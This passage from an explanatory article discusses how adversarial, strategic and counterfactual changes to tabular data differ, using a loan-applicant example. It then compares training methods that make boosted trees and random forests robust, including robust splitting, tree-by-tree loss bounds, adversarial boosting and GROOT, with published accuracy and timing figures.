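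The cost-based attack also treats the changeable features as independent, so it could extend a loan without adjusting the instalment. MoEvA2 handles such dependencies but measures the change with an ordinary norm. Djilani and colleagues mention CaFA, an attack that accounts for both costs and dependencies, but it was made for neural networks and uses their gradients.

### When the correct label changes too

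As in the Balance-Scale dataset, a changed row's new label can be correct. The true label for a loan applicant is whether she will repay, and some changes to her row affect that.

Suppose a search for the smallest valid change finds the row (4, 5). The same row can come about in four ways:

| What happens | What really changes | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| She forges papers that show four years in a job and $5,000 in savings | Nothing except the record | Adversarial example |
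| After four years in the job, she borrows $5,000 from her sister for the week of the application | The job is real, but the savings are temporary | Strategic behaviour |
| She works for four years and saves $5,000 | Her finances and the record | Genuine improvement |
| The lender tells her that it would have approved her with four years and $5,000 | Nothing | Counterfactual explanation |

All four can come from minimizing the distance from the original row, subject to approval and the rules for valid rows. The algorithm can't distinguish them because they differ in how the row came about and whether it accurately reflects her ability to repay.

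Researchers who study strategic behaviour usually treat the people being classified as reasonable rather than hostile. These people learn roughly how the classification rule works and change their data, for example by getting a better job, if the benefit is worth the effort. Kireev and colleagues also note that adversarial examples can help people whom a classifier harms, for instance by protecting their privacy.

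A counterfactual explanation can describe the model accurately and still be bad advice. Under L1 or L0, the smallest valid change for the applicant is (7, 0), so the lender would tell her to stay in a job for seven years and save nothing. But if she follows this advice and also saves $2,000, the lender refuses her.

Researchers disagree about whether an attack must preserve the true label. Kireev and colleagues don't require it. They count any possible row that gets the attacker what she wants within her budget as a threat. This makes sense for fraud, where the transaction is fraudulent whatever amount she enters. Vitorino and colleagues require a changed row to stay consistent with its class, because a network attack that evades detection but no longer does any damage is useless to the attacker. If she slows a flood of traffic until it is harmless, a classifier that labels it normal is correct.

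Whether a loan application counts as an adversarial example depends on whether the applicant is lying, which the lender usually can't tell from the row. If the lender changes the model to refuse everyone within L∞ distance 5 of (0, 0), a forger has to tell a bigger lie, but the model also refuses an honest applicant who has worked for four years and saved $5,000.

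## Training boosted trees to resist small changes

A lender can't adjust the thresholds in hundreds of trees by hand, but it can change how training chooses them. Ordinary training often puts thresholds very close to data points, which is one reason tiny changes to an input can flip a prediction.

### What an ordinary split leaves out

When XGBoost grows a tree, it tries many thresholds on every feature and keeps the split with the highest score:

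S = ½ · [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

Here G_L and H_L are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss over the rows that go left, G_R and H_R are the sums over the rows that go right, and G and H are the sums over all rows at the node. The parameters λ and γ penalize complicated trees.

The formula does not include the distance between the threshold and the nearest borrowers. A savings threshold of $4,000 gets the same score whether the nearest borrowers have $1,000 and $7,000 or $3,990 and $4,010, as long as the same borrowers fall on each side. In the second case, a change of just over $10 is enough to move either borrower across the threshold.

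Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, plotted the thresholds of a boosted model that tells handwritten 2s from 6s. More than 80% of the pixels in these images are either 0 or 1, so for most pixels a threshold of 0.5 separates dark from light just as well as one of 0.01. But the ordinary model had many thresholds close to 0 or 1, which a small change to a pixel can cross. A model trained for robustness had almost all of its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

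### Scoring a split by its worst case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, changed the score used to choose splits. They assume an attacker can move every training row by up to ε in each feature. For a given split, only the rows within ε of the threshold can end up on either side. The robust score is the lowest value of S the attacker can produce by moving these rows, and the algorithm picks the split with the highest robust score. With ε = 0, this is ordinary training.

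Suppose a node holds ten borrowers, five who repaid and five who defaulted. Split 1, on savings, classifies all ten correctly, but three borrowers of each kind lie within ε of the threshold. If an attacker moves all six across it, only four are still classified correctly. Split 2, on years in the job, misclassifies one borrower of each kind, but no borrower lies within ε of its threshold, so it classifies eight correctly whatever the attacker does. Robust training therefore chooses split 2, whereas ordinary training chooses split 1.

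Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, and training would need it for every candidate threshold. For boosted trees, Chen and her colleagues therefore compute S in only four cases and take the lowest. The table shows these scores for the ten borrowers at the start of training, when every predicted probability is 0.5, with λ and γ set to zero:

| Case | Split 1 | Split 2 |
|---|---|---|
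| No row moves | 5.00 | 1.80 |
| All nearby rows go left | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| All nearby rows go right | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| Nearby rows swap sides | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Lowest | 0.20 | 1.80 |

The four cases can miss the true worst case. If the three nearby defaulters go right and only two of the three nearby repayers go left, each side holds as many defaulters as repayers, and split 1 scores 0. The approximation still picks the correct split here, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished model will resist changes of size ε.

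### Exact distances before and after

Zhang and colleagues computed exact L∞ distances for models with ordinary training and models with robust splitting. The training values of ε and the accuracies below come from Chen and colleagues, whose group supplied the models:

| Dataset | Training ε | Mean r*, standard | Mean r*, robust | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | .014 | .270 | .980 | .980 |
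| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | .013 | .076 | .903 | .903 |
| webspam | 0.05 | .0008 | .015 | .992 | .983 |
| covtype | 0.2 | .028 | .045 | .877 | .847 |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | .004 | .009 | .760 | .709 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | .031 | .022 | .980 | .959 |

Some of the standard averages cover only 50 rows, while the robust averages cover 500 or 1,000, so small differences between the two distance columns mean little.

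On MNIST, the distance grows about 19-fold with no loss of accuracy. This dataset suits the method because most pixels are near 0 or 1, which leaves a wide gap for the thresholds. On HIGGS, the distance roughly doubles but stays below 1% of a feature's range, and accuracy falls by five percentage points. If rows of both classes lie close together, a model that gives the same answer to all rows within ε has to get some of them wrong.

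In all six cases, the average distance is smaller than the ε used in training, and on covtype it is less than a quarter of ε. Robust splitting considers one threshold at a time, but an attacker can cross many thresholds in different trees with a single change.

The ijcnn1 model seems to have become less robust. The smaller sample used for the exact method doesn't explain the drop, because Zhang and colleagues' attacks, averaged over 5,000 rows, also needed smaller changes on the robust version. Chen and colleagues had reported a rise, from .031 to .037, but they attacked only correctly classified rows, and the two groups may also have used different rows or versions of the model.

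Hard-label attacks can understate how much robust training helps. On MNIST, Sign-OPT's mean distance rises from .195 on the standard model to .513 on the robust model, a factor of 2.6, while r* rises by a factor of 19. Sign-OPT's distance is 14 times r* on the standard model but only 1.9 times r* on the robust model. Robust training probably removes many of the tiny weaknesses that hard-label attacks fail to find.

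### Bounding the loss tree by tree

Andriushchenko and Hein wanted a guarantee for the whole ensemble. With labels y of +1 and −1, a row keeps its correct label if y · F(x + δ) stays positive for every permitted change δ. The smallest value of this product is hard to compute for trees, so they bound it from below:

min y · F(x + δ) ≥ Σ min y · f_t(x + δ)

Both minima run over all changes of at most ε, and the sum runs over the trees. The right side is the simplest verification bound, which adds up the attacker's best leaf in each tree even if no single row reaches all those leaves. If the bound is positive, no permitted change can flip the label. For the applicant at (0, 0) with ε = 3.5, the highest leaves within reach are +1, −1 and −0.5. They add up to −0.5, so the lender still refuses her.

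For stumps under L∞, training can use the exact worst case instead, because the algorithm can treat each feature separately. Training with the simpler stump-by-stump bound gave almost the same robustness and took about a quarter of the time.

During training, the algorithm chooses each split and its leaf values together to minimize the bound on the loss. With the exponential loss e^(−y·F), the ten borrowers start with a total loss of 10. Split 1 can't reduce it, because any pair of leaf values that lowers the loss on the four safe rows raises it more on the six that can cross. Its best leaf values are therefore both zero. Split 2 has leaf values of −0.69 and +0.69 and lowers the loss to 8, so the algorithm chooses split 2.

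Here the attacker moves after the leaf values are fixed, as she would in practice. The four-case score instead fits the leaf values to the moved rows, so split 1 still scored 0.20 after the swap.

The algorithm then prunes each tree to make sure it lowers the bound for the whole ensemble. This is slower than ordinary boosting. In the worst case, training time grows with n², where n is the number of rows, compared with n log n for XGBoost.

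Andriushchenko and Hein compared four kinds of boosted model with trees of depth 4. The robust error is the percentage of test rows that the model gets wrong or that some change within ε can make wrong. Each cell gives the ordinary test error, then the robust error:

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust splitting | Tree-by-tree bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 26.6 / 46.8 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
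| cod-rna | 0.025 | 3.4 / 37.6 | 10.9 / 24.8 | 10.2 / 24.2 | 6.9 / 21.3 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 2.3 / 15.1 | 0.5 / 6.9 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7 / 99.8 | 5.5 / 14.1 | 3.1 / 13.2 | 3.6 / 8.0 |
| Two kinds of road sign | 0.031 | 0.9 / 6.0 | 1.0 / 8.4 | 1.5 / 9.7 | 2.6 / 4.7 |

The tree-by-tree bound gives the lowest robust error on all five datasets and on the three others in the comparison. It also raises ordinary error, which goes from 22.7% to 27.3% on the diabetes data and doubles on cod-rna. Robust splitting has a lower ordinary error than the bound on four of the five datasets. On the road signs, adversarial training and robust splitting leave the model more vulnerable than ordinary training does.

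The bound does not account for conflicts between trees, so it can be loose. For the ordinary 2-or-6 model, it is uninformative because it allows a robust error of 100%. For the model trained with the bound, it gives 4.1%, close to the exact 3.8%. A loose bound raises the loss that training minimizes, so training favours ensembles for which the bound is tight.

### Training on adversarial examples

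The oldest of these defences changes the training data rather than the split score. In adversarial boosting, which Kantchelian and colleagues proposed in 2015, each round attacks the current ensemble and adds the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the next tree's training data. Chen and colleagues note that this made the 2-or-6 model more robust under L0 but less robust under L1, L2 and L∞.

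They suggest that the order of the trees is the cause. The first trees are trained without adversarial examples and stay in the final model with their weaknesses. The choice of examples may matter more, since the 2015 method generated them by minimizing L0. Andriushchenko and Hein also added examples in every round but generated them with Cube, an L∞ attack. This cut the robust error on the same pair of digits from 89.6% to 15.1%, even though the first trees were just as vulnerable.

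A simpler method is to attack a finished model, add the adversarial rows to the training set, and retrain from the beginning. Rajhans and Khawarey did this with Square Attack in their July 2026 study, adding rows equal to 25% of the training set. On the UNSW-NB15 network data, XGBoost's robustness index rose by 0.075 under Square Attack and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, so the gain extended to an attack not used in training. On the phishing data, the index under Square Attack rose much more, from 0.372 to 0.755, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.001.

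The phishing random forest got slightly worse, falling from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarey think that the adversarial rows, made at the maximum ε of 0.3, were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust. All these figures come from attacks with small query budgets. Unlike the exact robust errors above, they don't rule out adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

### Faster methods and what training costs

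Later work on single trees and forests made the worst-case calculation more flexible, and then faster. *TREANT* (2020), by Calzavara and others, can minimize any convex loss under attack and lets users describe the attacker with rules for each feature. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), it is slow because it runs an iterative solver for every split.

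*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) replaces the solver with a direct calculation. Its algorithm, GROOT, scores splits by Gini impurity, which is 0 if each side contains one class and 0.5 if both sides are evenly mixed. For split 1, the attacker can mix both sides evenly, so the worst-case impurity is 0.5, the same as with no split. For split 2, it is 0.32. GROOT computes this worst case in constant time per candidate split, and Vos and Verwer report that GROOT is about 100 times faster than TREANT. The parameter ρ sets the balance between accuracy for ordinary users and robustness against attackers. GROOT can build a random forest but isn't a boosting method.

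*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared these methods in 2025 on six datasets, with at most 10,000 rows each. It set the attack size for each dataset so that about 10% of an ordinary random forest's correct predictions would flip. Each cell gives the median accuracy, the accuracy under attack and the training time in seconds:

| Method | Card fraud | Malware | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
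| Ordinary GBDT | .76 / .03 / 2.2 | .56 / .45 / 1.9 | .85 / .80 / 0.2 |
| GBDT, robust splitting | .74 / .41 / 3.1 | .59 / .46 / 14 | .91 / .80 / 0.3 |
| Boosting with Andriushchenko and Hein's method | .78 / .78 / 2,823 | .60 / .60 / 442 | .92 / .90 / 36 |
| Ordinary random forest | .77 / .10 / 0.3 | .58 / .41 / 0.6 | .92 / .83 / 0.2 |
| Random forest, GROOT | .77 / .76 / 2.5 | .59 / .58 / 3.2 | .94 / .92 / 0.5 |

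GROOT nearly matches Andriushchenko and Hein's method on the fraud data in less than a thousandth of the time. TREANT took 2,905 seconds on the small ionosphere dataset and didn't finish within the 48-hour limit on the three largest. These times cover only the final training run. A lender would also have to train and verify many candidate models to choose the settings.

The study concludes that robust splitting did not make boosted trees more robust, and the researchers can't explain why. The fraud results contradict this conclusion, since robust splitting raises accuracy under attack from .03 to .41. On the malware and ionosphere data, though, it brings almost no gain over an ordinary GBDT.

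According to the study, a model can also appear robust by mostly predicting the more common class. The equal figures of .78 for Andriushchenko and Hein's method could come from such a model or from one that really resists these attacks. On some datasets, including German credit data and census incomes, choosing an ordinary model's settings for robustness worked nearly as well as special training.

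### Which changes the training covers

The fraud figures are less reassuring because the attack is so small, with an ε of 0.000152. If the features run from 0 to 1, as is usual in this research, that is 15 cents in a column that runs from 0 to $1,000. Such a change fools the ordinary GBDT on most rows, which is alarming, and it is good that training can fix this. But a fraudster can change an amount by $50 or use a different card, and resistance to a 15-cent change is little evidence that the model would resist those changes.

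Training against small L∞ changes can also help against small L1 and L2 changes. A change is never larger under L∞ than under L1 or L2, so a guarantee up to ε in L∞ also holds up to ε in the other two. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, robust splitting for L∞ also raised the exact mean L2 distance from .043 to .670. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes a single feature by more than ε, which L0 counts as the smallest possible change.

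Cost-aware training replaces the single ε with limits based on how hard each feature is to change. Chen and colleagues already allow a separate ε for every feature, GROOT accepts a box-shaped set of limits, and TREANT accepts rules. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* applies the idea to security data, where a feature may be easy to raise but hard to lower.

Such limits can change which split is best. Suppose the lender checks savings with the applicant's bank, so nobody can misstate them. Then no borrower can cross the threshold of split 1, so it classifies all ten correctly and becomes the better choice. If borrowers can overstate their savings but have no reason to understate them, only the three nearby defaulters can cross. Split 1 then gets seven right in the worst case, and split 2 is still better with eight.

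This answers much of the objection, but the lender has to know how much applicants can change each feature. If it assumes that nobody can overstate savings by more than $1,000, the training offers no protection against an applicant who borrows $5,000 to inflate her balance. If the limits are too generous, the model loses accuracy defending against changes that nobody would make. A box also lets the attacker change every feature to its limit at once, even if she could make only one of those changes, and it includes impossible rows, such as a loan whose instalment doesn't match its length. Training against these extra rows can make the model less accurate, though not less secure.

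Categories need their own limits. The 2025 study numbered them and treated the numbers as distances, which its researchers acknowledge is a distortion. If a lender codes a car loan as 1, a house loan as 2 and a business loan as 3, a limit of 1 lets the attacker switch from a car to a house but not from a car to a business. The same limit would allow different switches if the lender had numbered the purposes in another order, so any match with the difficulty of forging a business plan would be a coincidence.
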